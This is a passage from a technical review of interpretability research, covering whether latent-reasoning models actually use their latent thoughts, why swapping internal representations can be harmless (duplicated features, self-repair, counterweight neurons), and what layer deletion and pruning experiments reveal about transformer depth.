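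He also argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because it kept 9 of its 58 legal moves when zeros replaced its latent thoughts, compared with 1 of 48 before. As he acknowledges, though, the two versions lost almost the same number of legal moves, 49 and 47. A test of Monet in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. Before reinforcement learning, zeros lowered Monet's accuracy from 76% to 41%. Afterwards, its accuracy was 85% with zeros and 83% with its own thoughts.

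### Making the thoughts worth reading

Viveiros and colleagues studied Monet, LVR and two other visual models, ILVR and LanteRn. They replaced the models' latent thoughts with zeros, random numbers, or vectors computed from a piece of an unrelated image, and also tried skipping the thoughts altogether. On two benchmarks, each model stayed within two percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one of these four changes. Taking the best of four noisy results makes a small drop more likely, but the researchers' statistical tests also showed that, for every model, at least one change caused no significant drop in accuracy.

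They then gave the models better thoughts, computed from the correct helper image. This should have helped if the answer stage could use thoughts but had been given poor ones. On VisCoT, a data set with correct helper images, most scores rose by no more than one point and the largest gain was four points, so these models also have trouble using good thoughts.

Viveiros and colleagues suspected the training data. The helper images are mostly pieces cut from the original picture, and the model can see the original picture anyway. To test the idea, they retrained LanteRn in two ways. One model saw the normal images. For the other, they blacked out the relevant region of each image but still computed the thoughts from the missing piece, so the thoughts were the only place to find it. Accuracy in per cent:

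| Latent thoughts | Normal images | Relevant region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| From the correct helper image | 79 | 75 |
| From an unrelated image | 78 | 61 |
| Random numbers | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |
| Model trained with placeholders only | 79 | 59 |

On normal images, replacing the correct latent thoughts with those from an unrelated image lowered the score by one point. With the region hidden, the same replacement lowered it by 14 points and left the model barely better than one that had never had useful thoughts. The architecture and training method were the same in both cases. This is the most direct evidence that models learn not to use latent thoughts when they can get the same information elsewhere.

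Viveiros and colleagues say that hiding part of the image makes the task artificial. In their second test, all the information was visible but hard to use. They trained LanteRn on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with a helper image that showed the completed rotation. The model solved 86% of the puzzles with thoughts computed from the correct helper image, but only 30% with thoughts from another puzzle's helper image, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model can therefore learn to use latent thoughts even when the question is fully visible, if they save it a difficult step.

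When the model had to produce its own thoughts, however, it solved only 33% of the puzzles, compared with 34% for a model trained with placeholders. LanteRn had learned to use good thoughts but not to produce them. The 86% result shows that the model does use its thoughts, but a researcher who tested only its normal performance might conclude that it ignores them, because swapping in another puzzle's thoughts lowered accuracy only from 33% to 30%. A swap can be nearly harmless because the receiver's own vectors are as bad as the donor's.

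### A model that follows its thoughts

Wei and colleagues also built CALR, a model whose training is designed to encourage the answer stage to use the latent thoughts. It has the same base model as the RoT they tested and also produces 32 latent thoughts. During training, a separate reader receives the thoughts without the question and must produce the answer and the written solution. The reader's weights are frozen, so training can reduce its errors only by putting the necessary information into the thoughts. The researchers also hid the question from CALR's own answer stage during part of the training, always at first and less often later. In normal use, the answer stage can see the question.

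On the 300 arithmetic problems, CALR gave the results below, in per cent:

| Answer stage receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and own thoughts | 64.3 |
| Question and another problem's thoughts | 1.4 |
| Question and one fixed sequence | 1.1 |
| Question and random vectors | 1.7 |
| Question only | 0.8 |
| Own thoughts only | 61.9 |

Swapping CALR's latent thoughts between questions destroyed its accuracy and left only 1.3% of its answers unchanged. A model trained to answer directly from the question gets 26.2% right on the full test set, but CALR made little use of the question once the thoughts were present. In effect, its answers depend on the question only through the thoughts z, which have become a bottleneck like the [CLS] token in front of a classifier.

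This large loss could mean that CALR reasons in its thoughts, or only that the thoughts contain the final answer, which the answer stage then copies. To distinguish between these explanations, Wei and colleagues transplanted an intermediate result.

Here is an invented pair of problems like those they looked for:

- Receiver: 3 boxes hold 8 pencils each, and Ann adds 6. The steps are 3 × 8 = 24 and 24 + 6 = 30.
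- Donor: 5 bags hold 4 apples each, and Ben adds 10. The steps are 5 × 4 = 20 and 20 + 10 = 30.

Both problems have the answer 30, so copying a final answer from either set of thoughts would give 30. If the model uses the donor's intermediate result in the receiver's calculation, it should instead compute 20 + 6 = 26.

CALR produces its thoughts in four blocks of eight, and each block can draw on the earlier ones. The researchers replaced the receiver's second block with the donor's and had the model regenerate the third and fourth blocks. They then passed the receiver's original first two blocks and the two regenerated ones to the separate reader, which gave the predicted mixed answer in 75% of 120 cases and in 80% of another 120.

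Two controls support this interpretation. When the researchers gave the donor's second block straight to the reader and left the later blocks alone, the mixed answer appeared in 0.8% of cases, or one in 120. The transplanted number therefore took effect through the thoughts that came after it. They also used donors with the same intermediate result but a different final answer. Accuracy on the receiver's problem was then 87.5% and 82.5% in the two sets, the same as when they put the model's own block back. (These figures are far above CALR's usual accuracy, so the selected problems were probably easier than average.)

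Unlike the harmless swap, this one changed the output. In three out of four cases, the donor's vector produced the specific wrong answer the researchers had predicted. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that answer so often.

CALR's training also affected whether later thoughts use earlier ones. In a broader test on all 1,319 problems, Wei and colleagues replaced the earlier blocks with another problem's while the model produced the later ones. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 45.4%, even though the answer stage still received the original early blocks. An otherwise similar version, trained to produce all 32 thoughts at once, had never had to build on its own earlier thoughts. It did not use them in this test either, and its accuracy barely changed, from 51.1% to 51.0%.

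### Why the studies disagree

Some of the evidence that latent thoughts matter comes from removing or damaging them. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a 2026 model that can move between written and latent steps when it solves mathematics problems. Its developers tested it on problems it had already solved with the help of latent steps, so its baseline accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 81.0% when the latent steps were skipped, to 90.5% when the thoughts were replaced with random vectors of the same length, and to 33.3% when they were replaced with zeros. The developers concluded that the latent steps perform necessary computation.

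The losses are hard to interpret because they were measured on problems that the model had already solved, where a changed answer can only be a loss. In the MMLU test, 17.9% of Llama 3's answers changed with no net effect, because improvements offset the damage. Counting only the questions that Llama 3 first got right would have shown a loss there too. The set of solved problems may also have been as small as 21, since all three of Switch's percentages fit a sample of that size, with two, four and fourteen answers lost.

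Removing a model's latent thoughts tests whether the model needs thoughts to be present. RoT lost nearly all its accuracy on arithmetic when its thoughts were missing, but almost none when they came from another problem. So a loss after removal, on arithmetic or any other task, can't show that a model uses what its thoughts encode about the question. Of the studies here, only CALR's transplants and the tests on retrained LanteRn models show such use.

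Regular patterns inside the thoughts cannot settle the matter either. Kshirsagar recounts a dispute over CODI, another latent reasoning model. One group reported that CODI's thoughts alternate between storing results and computing with them, but a later group found the same alternation in control models that lacked the latent reasoning loop or had not gone through the same training stages.

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Latent thoughts add little on exam questions that test recall, or on questions about a picture that is still in view. On the rotation puzzles, they could supply a step that was hard for the model, and the model learned to use them. But the task can't be the whole explanation. RoT and CALR used the same arithmetic problems, base model and number of thoughts, yet swapping the thoughts had no effect on one and made the other fail completely.

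The remaining factor is training, especially whether the model could lower its loss without relying on the content of its latent thoughts. RoT and DLR always had the question, the chess model had the position, and the visual models had the picture. When researchers blocked or weakened this alternative by hiding part of the image or the whole question, the models came to depend on the content of their thoughts. The information available during the test matters less. CALR had access to the question during the swap and still followed the thoughts taken from another question.

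The case is stronger for LanteRn, where only the data changed, than for CALR, which differs from RoT in several ways. CALR's training also rewards thoughts from which a decoder can recover the written solution, and that alone might make them more useful. Wei and colleagues trained versions of CALR without some of these parts, and one with neither the separate reader nor the hidden question reached 39.7% accuracy, close to RoT's 37.8% on the same problems. They report only accuracy for these versions. Swapping the thoughts in each version would show which part of the training makes a model use its latent thoughts.

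## Do duplicated features and backup components explain a harmless swap?

A swap can be harmless for at least four reasons. Later layers may not use the part of the vector that is specific to the input. That part may be so small that any donor's vector is almost the same as the receiver's own. Other parts of the network may hold the same information. Or later components may compensate for the damage by changing their outputs, which researchers call self-repair.

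DLR's latent codes were an example of unread content, and the chess model's latent thoughts were nearly constant. Duplicated features and self-repair are more familiar explanations because both are common in trained networks, but they explain harmless deletions much better than harmless swaps.

### When one copy is wrong

Suppose a network has to report whether a picture contains a dog. Two neurons are each 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is 1 (a logical OR). Setting one neuron to 0 doesn't change the output. If there is a dog, the other neuron is still 1, and if there isn't, both neurons were already 0.

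We now replace one copy with its value from another picture chosen at random. If the original picture has no dog and the other picture has one, the copies are 0 and 1, and the network wrongly outputs "dog". This happens for a quarter of all pairs, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

A third copy can prevent this. Suppose each copy is +1 for a dog and −1 for no dog, and the output follows the sign of their sum. If one copy is swapped, the two correct copies still determine the output. If two copies are swapped for those of the same donor, the output matches the donor's. Deleting two copies by setting them to 0 is still harmless, because the remaining copy determines the sign.

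With n copies, k of them replaced, and a donor that disagrees with the receiver, the sums are

after deletion: (n − k) × b

after a swap: (n − k) × b − k × b = (n − 2k) × b

Each wrong copy cancels a correct one, so a swap reduces the margin twice as fast as a deletion does. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Readout | One deleted | One swapped | Two deleted | Two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
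| OR of two copies | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Majority of three copies | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| AND of two copies | 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 |

The last row is an exception. If the output is 1 only when both copies are 1, deleting a copy does more harm than swapping it, because a 0 there means "no dog" rather than "no information". With duplicated features, swaps should do more harm than deletions only if the deletion adds no false information. Deletion and swapping can also give very different results in real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests neurons in language models on questions that need an intermediate fact, and reports that zero-ablation and resampling, a form of swap, "disagree completely about the same neurons".

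Zeroing the registers also disrupts attention, so it does more than remove their content. Replacing them with average registers comes closer to removing only the content, so the useful comparison in the DINO experiment is between average registers and shuffled ones, which come from another image. If later layers used the registers' content alongside other copies of it, another image's registers should do more harm than average ones. They did more harm in Drexlin and colleagues' image decoder, but Parodi and colleagues found no consistent difference.

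### Information spread through a layer

Trained networks often hold more copies of a fact than a task needs. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on randomly chosen neurons from the last layer before a network's classifier. In ResNet50, that layer has 2,048 neurons. A probe on a random 20% of them sorted small photographs into the ten categories of the CIFAR10 data set with an accuracy within 5% of that of a probe on the full layer.

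They also measured how many neurons one could discard at random and still keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The figures are percentages of the layer:

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR10 (10 categories) | CIFAR100 (100) | Flowers (102) | Pets (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 16-pixel patches | 384 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 95 |

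Neurons can be redundant without being copies of each other. Nanda and colleagues found that once k passed a certain threshold, k randomly chosen neurons gave about the same accuracy as the first k principal components, the k directions along which the layer's vectors vary most. If 2,048 neurons each hold a different mixture of 50 underlying quantities, almost any 50 of those neurons are enough to work out all 50 quantities. When the researchers retrained a network with a narrower layer, the redundancy fell considerably, as expected if it depends on spare capacity.

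However, Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for every subset of neurons. A readout already trained on all 2,048 neurons might fail if 80% of them held values from another image. They also warn that discarding neurons can widen the gap in accuracy between categories, which average accuracy doesn't show.

The routes between components are also redundant. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm that removes connections from a language model as long as the model can still copy a repeated sequence. Using prompts with common or rare tokens, they obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed in structure but worked on each other's prompts. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues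 suggest that many connections are individually dispensable because the computation can take another route.

They also swapped internal representations between common-token and rare-token prompts and found them interchangeable. They read this as a sign that both kinds of prompt go through the same computation. A harmless swap between inputs that need the same processing doesn't show that the swapped representation is dispensable.

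### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The model's score, or logit, for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name.

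Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, which they called name movers. They replaced the output of all three with averages over sentences of the same form but with unrelated names. This removes the names but keeps information about the sentence's grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then looked for heads that affected the output more after the removal and selected eight, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled the original name movers. The other four did different things, such as copying both names equally or tracking the subject of the sentence.

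*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the backups matter. Removing the three name movers changed the logit difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group separately.

Their method searches for such backups by measuring every head's effect twice:

growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

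A dormant backup has almost no effect in the intact model, so it looks like an irrelevant head there. The growth score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other groups of three heads instead of the name movers, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

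Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while fixing the outputs of the selected backup heads at their values in the intact model, and the logit difference fell sharply. This test distinguishes self-repair from static duplication, because a static duplicate would still supply its copy with its output fixed.

### How much do models repair?

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

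In one study of a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, researchers ran 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the token the model had originally favoured. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

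The restoration came partly from some later attention layers, which contributed more than before, and partly from late feed-forward steps. These steps normally lower the logit of the favoured token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less when the attention layer's contribution was missing. At layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure.

They illustrate both mechanisms with a toy model. The input is u, a component normally computes x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). The two candidates for f are

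erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to 0 leaves y at 0 with erasure and at u with self-repair. Setting x to a donor's value u′ still gives 0 with erasure, but gives u′ + u with self-repair, because the backup supplies the missing signal without removing the donor's. To repair a swap, f would have to equal u − x, which adds the receiver's signal and subtracts the donor's.

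The experiment took its replacements from other prompts but measured only the logit of the originally favoured token. The restored 70% therefore doesn't measure how much the donor's output raised the logit of another token, which could change the model's answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the tests to single heads and ordinary text (this is a different Nanda from the one in the redundancy study). Across several model families, they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. They call a head's own contribution to the logit of the correct next token its direct effect, and define

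self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If removing a head's contribution of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose above its original value.

Normalisation produced part of the repair without any other component changing its output. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the final residual stream vector. The last normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With S and S′ for the divisor before and after the removal, Rushing and Nanda derive

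change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a logit is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. In their measurements, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication.

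This part of self-repair can't explain steady accuracy, though. The last normalisation enlarges the contributions to all the logits by the same factor, which doesn't change which token scores highest, apart from the effect of any constant offset. Earlier normalisations could still matter, because later layers compute with their results.

### Backups or counterweights?

Rushing and Nanda also traced some repair to a small number of neurons that normally counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3 because the neuron's subtraction disappears too, even though no other component has replaced the head.

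Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They gave four language models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the difference between the logits for "true" and "false". The researchers set these core neurons to values along a scale:

- λ = 1 is the neuron's own value.
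- λ = 0 is halfway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which is true.
- λ = −1 is its value for the opposite statement, a full swap.

They then measured how much 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping line:

contribution = constant + γ × λ

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the direction acted as a counterweight to the core neurons. It opposed them more when their signal was strong and less when it was absent, and it often supported the correct verdict when the signal was reversed. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at intermediate values of λ that were not used in the fit. A backup that switched on only when a signal disappeared should produce a bend in the graph rather than a straight line.

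A fixed counterweight can make a swap harmless only if it already cancels the component in the intact network. In the example of the head and the neuron, the total is λ − 0.7λ = 0.3λ. It goes from 0.3 to 0 after a deletion and to −0.3 after a swap, so the swap still changes the total twice as much. With a counterweight of −1, the total is 0 at every value of λ, but then the head made no net contribution even before the swap. Ahmad and colleagues' own swaps were far from harmless, since swapping the core neurons removed 53% to 57% of the models' total effect on the verdict.

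Their evidence for counterweights is good for the cases they examined, but they chose the 81 directions because these were linked to words for truth and falsehood. Seven of the ten heads they could test on GPT-2's name task fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because that figure is a share of a head's direct effect, measured on ordinary text.

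*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both processes occur in one model. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copied tokens suppressed them less. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place but removed their direct contribution from the input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still became less active, but the backup heads hardly responded, so the backup heads' usual response can't come from the loss of that direct input alone.

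Counterweights may also be less common in vision transformers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer partly cancels what the previous one added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, even though it has backup heads. They cite earlier work that found layers' additions tended to reinforce each other in vision transformers.

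### What would each explanation predict for registers?

Parodi and colleagues replaced all four registers together after every block, so copies shared among the registers can't explain the result. The [CLS] token and the patches could also hold copies, and they clearly do hold copies of the image's category. But these make a swap harmless only if they outweigh the donor image's copies in the registers.

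In the last layer of the small DINOv3, 29% of [CLS]'s attention goes to the registers. As a crude model, suppose that each token's evidence about the category counts in proportion to the attention it receives. Replacing the registers with average ones would then leave 71% of the evidence, all of it for the right category. Using another image's registers instead would add 29% for a wrong category, which should lower accuracy somewhat on images where the other tokens are less clear. No such drop appeared, so either the category information in registers counts for much less than their share of attention, or the shuffle introduced little false information.

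The patch vectors suggest that the shuffle introduced little content from other images. In the small DINOv2 with registers, replacing the registers with their averages lowered the patches' cosine with their normal direction to 0.959, and shuffling them lowered it to 0.952. For small changes, one minus the cosine is proportional to the squared size of the change, so the squared change was about 1.17 times as large with shuffling (0.048 against 0.041). The ratio should have been about 2 if the donors' content had been as strong as the image's own and unrelated to it. This estimate assumes that the patches respond in proportion to the registers, but the low ratio fits the partial cancelling expected when a register mixes updates from many images. The shuffle may then have been closer to a deletion than to a swap with one donor, and duplicated features remain a possible explanation.

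Self-repair is possible too, but the existing data neither support it nor rule it out. The usual formula doesn't apply, because a register has no direct effect on the tests and acts only through the other tokens. The reasons for a harmless swap nevertheless predict different results in experiments that nobody has reported for registers:

| Reason | Exaggerate the donor's content | Also replace another token that holds the information | Hold later layers' outputs fixed |
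|---|---|---|---|
| Content unread | No loss | No extra loss | No loss |
| Content nearly constant | Loss appears | No extra loss | No loss |
| Copies elsewhere | Loss appears | Large extra loss | No loss |
| Self-repair | Loss once the repair falls short | Extra loss if that token feeds the repair | Loss appears |

To exaggerate the content, one would multiply the donor register's difference from the average register by two or three, then add the result to the average. If later layers use this difference but it is normally too small to matter, enlarging it should hurt performance. A random change of the same size would serve as a control, since any large change can hurt performance by making the register unlike those the network normally produces.

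The search for copies could start with segmentation and correspondence, which depend on the patches. In the models with registers, zeroing [CLS] cost these tests less than a point, and so did shuffling the registers. Perhaps the patches can get global information from either source. To find out, we could replace [CLS] with its average, then the registers, then both, and calculate

interaction = loss from both − loss from [CLS] − loss from registers

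A large positive interaction would mean that each had compensated for the other. In the OR example, the losses are 50, 0 and 0, so the interaction is 50. A value near zero would be less informative, because the patches might hold further copies.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two related features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The study takes this as evidence of redundancy. But backups and the OR example produce the opposite pattern, a joint loss larger than the sum. The AND example gives a ratio of 0.5 because removing either copy already does all the damage. A ratio below 1 therefore shows that the effects overlap, but doesn't show that the network could do without either feature.

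To distinguish copies from self-repair, we could adapt the freezing test that Gong and colleagues used on backup heads. One block would receive the swapped registers and update [CLS] and the patches as usual, while the later blocks would add exactly what they add in an unaltered run. That block has to respond to the swap because freezing everything after the swap would restore the normal result. If accuracy were lower than when the later blocks could respond, they must have been correcting the swap. If it stayed the same, the swap had done no damage that needed repair.

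Swapping the registers one at a time is also necessary, even though replacing all four was harmless. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that two parts can be harmless to remove together and still matter separately. If one register adds 1 to some quantity and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the result. Registers from the same donor might offset each other in this way, but one donor register among three of the image's own would not.

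## How much do layers contribute if they can be removed?

A register in a twelve-layer vision transformer starts as the same vector for every image and then receives twenty-four additions, two from each layer. These additions may leave little trace of the image, because each could be small or nearly the same for every image, or a later layer could cancel it. The simplest way to measure what a layer contributes is to remove it from a trained network and see what gets worse.

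### Many paths through one network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, did this with residual networks, image classifiers whose blocks add their output to their input, as transformer layers do. For two blocks,

y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The input can reach the output through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither. Every further block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks have 2ⁿ. Twelve blocks have 4,096 paths, with a mean length of six blocks. One path goes through all twelve, and one skips them all and delivers the starting vector unchanged. Deleting a block destroys the half of the paths that go through it and leaves 2,048. (Counting a transformer layer's two additions separately gives 2²⁴ paths, about 17 million.)

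A network without these shortcuts has only one path. Veit and colleagues trained one such network, a 15-layer VGG, to sort small photographs into ten categories, and deleting any one layer reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting ten random blocks raised the error rate from about 6% to around 20%, and deleting twenty severely reduced performance. Swapping the positions of random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually. Veit and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are combined by vote, where losing a few members lowers accuracy only a little.

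The comparison misleads if it suggests that the paths contribute equally and independently. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the training signal travelled back to the first layer along paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. These short paths are also the most likely to survive deletion. Deleting ten blocks leaves 34% of the paths of length 5 and 1.5% of those of length 17, but only 0.1% of all paths. (The paper gives the last figure as roughly a millionth, but 2⁻¹⁰ is about a thousandth.) When the researchers retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at a time, so that it never used the long paths, its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training.

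The paths also depend on each other. Because f₂ is nonlinear, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) doesn't split into one part for y₀ and another for f₁(y₀). Deleting the first block therefore changes what the second one computes, and the change carries through every later block. Blocks in transformers also clearly differ in importance, whereas counting paths would make them all equally important, since each lies on exactly half of the paths.

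### Deleting and reordering layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, and also swapped the order of neighbouring layers. To delete a layer, they left out what it adds to the residual stream. This is much milder than zeroing a register, because the stream keeps everything the other layers have added, and the next layer still receives a fairly ordinary vector.

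When Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's 72% to 95% of the time. At the low end, losing one layer changed more than a quarter of the predicted tokens. Deeper models were more robust, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic.

From these results and others, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of processing:

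- Detokenization: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering: the next layers build up a description of the text but make little progress towards predicting the next token.
- Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many components each favour some plausible next tokens, so losing one of them matters little.
- Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that would add noise to the prediction.

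They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and the evidence as tentative. The first layer's importance is also hard to interpret. They think of this layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so removing it gives all later layers input unlike anything they were trained on. As with zeroed registers, the damage reflects both lost information and an implausible input.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) altered whole stretches of middle layers in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, without retraining it. Running the middle layers in random order did the least harm, followed by running them in reverse, running them all in parallel on the same input and averaging the results, and skipping them. Since skipping the layers did more harm than reordering them, they contribute something useful even when their input comes from the wrong layer. Replacing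 every middle layer with a copy of the centre one was by far the most harmful change, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing, so layers may do different work even if the network can do without them one at a time.

### Which tasks fail first?

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many layers at once. To choose n neighbouring layers, they compared the vector x at the last token before and after each possible stretch:

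angular distance = (1/π) × arccos(cosine of the angle between x before layer l and x before layer l + n)

A distance of 0 means the stretch left the vector's direction unchanged. They removed the stretch with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the network but did not include the final layer, and then briefly fine-tuned the remaining layers to repair the join.

Removing more layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam questions used in the latent-thought tests, until accuracy dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models of the time. Fine-tuning helped only modestly on this test, so it can't explain why accuracy stayed nearly flat before the drop.

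The error in predicting ordinary text, however, rose steadily with every layer removed. In Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Testing only on MMLU would therefore have missed the contribution of nearly half of the model's layers.

Arithmetic could fail first because the removed layers did the calculating, or because small errors add up over a long written solution. Gromov and colleagues tested the second explanation by having the pruned model write out its reasoning on MMLU. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat as layers were removed, which counts against that explanation. However, even the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way, compared with about 69% when it answered directly.

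Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, offer stronger evidence. They asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still lowered accuracy substantially. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 sharply increased the number of unmatched brackets in computer code. However, most single-layer removals barely worsened summaries of news articles.

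Shrestha and colleagues also measured how well pruned models recover. After losing a quarter of its layers and being fine-tuned on the unpruned model's answers, Llama kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write a solution. Fine-tuning all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems did not fully restore accuracy on its test problems either. Llama's accuracy had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9%, and it recovered to 51.5%. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. The team had a single graphics processor and modest amounts of data, and doesn't claim that full recovery is impossible.

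*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compares ways of choosing layers to remove and finds that which layers seem redundant depends on the test data and score used. It therefore questions whether redundancy is a property of the network itself. In one of its models, removing seven layers lowered the average over six multiple-choice tests from 75.9% to between 57.7% and 62.5%, depending on the search method. Guessing would give about 37.5%, so even the best selection lost about a third of the model's advantage over chance. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports that redundant layers are in different places in different architectures, and not always in one continuous stretch of late layers.

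### What late layers do

A late layer can matter for predicting the next token yet hardly affect the layers after it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how this changed what all later layers added to the internal state. The change was large when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network and small when it was in the second half. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token at the current position.

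The contrast was sharper when Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a late layer this way barely changed the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly adjusts next-token probabilities and seldom computes results that other positions use.

The sizes of the layers' additions fit this account. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the stream it was added to. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply in the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Around the middle, the additions also changed from mostly opposing the stream's direction to mostly reinforcing it.

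Neither harder mathematics problems nor questions requiring more facts visibly involved later layers, although they should have if models used depth to build one result on another. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the streams of a larger Qwen 2.5 model from those of a smaller one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model did similar work in smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise reports that Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write long chains of reasoning, under-use their depth.

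This seems to conflict with how easily arithmetic fails when layers are removed. Perhaps a calculation uses the same layers whether the problem is easy or hard, and fails when one of them is missing. Csordás and colleagues used only ten problems for most of their main measurements, so they may also have missed rare effects, although they took the largest effect over all tokens to reduce that risk.

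### Does the growing stream make late layers weak?

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why a late layer might change its input so little. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the residual stream has a length of about √L after L layers. The thirteenth addition turns the stream by about 16 degrees, and the eighty-first by only about 6. After the next normalisation, this change of direction is nearly all that remains of the addition.

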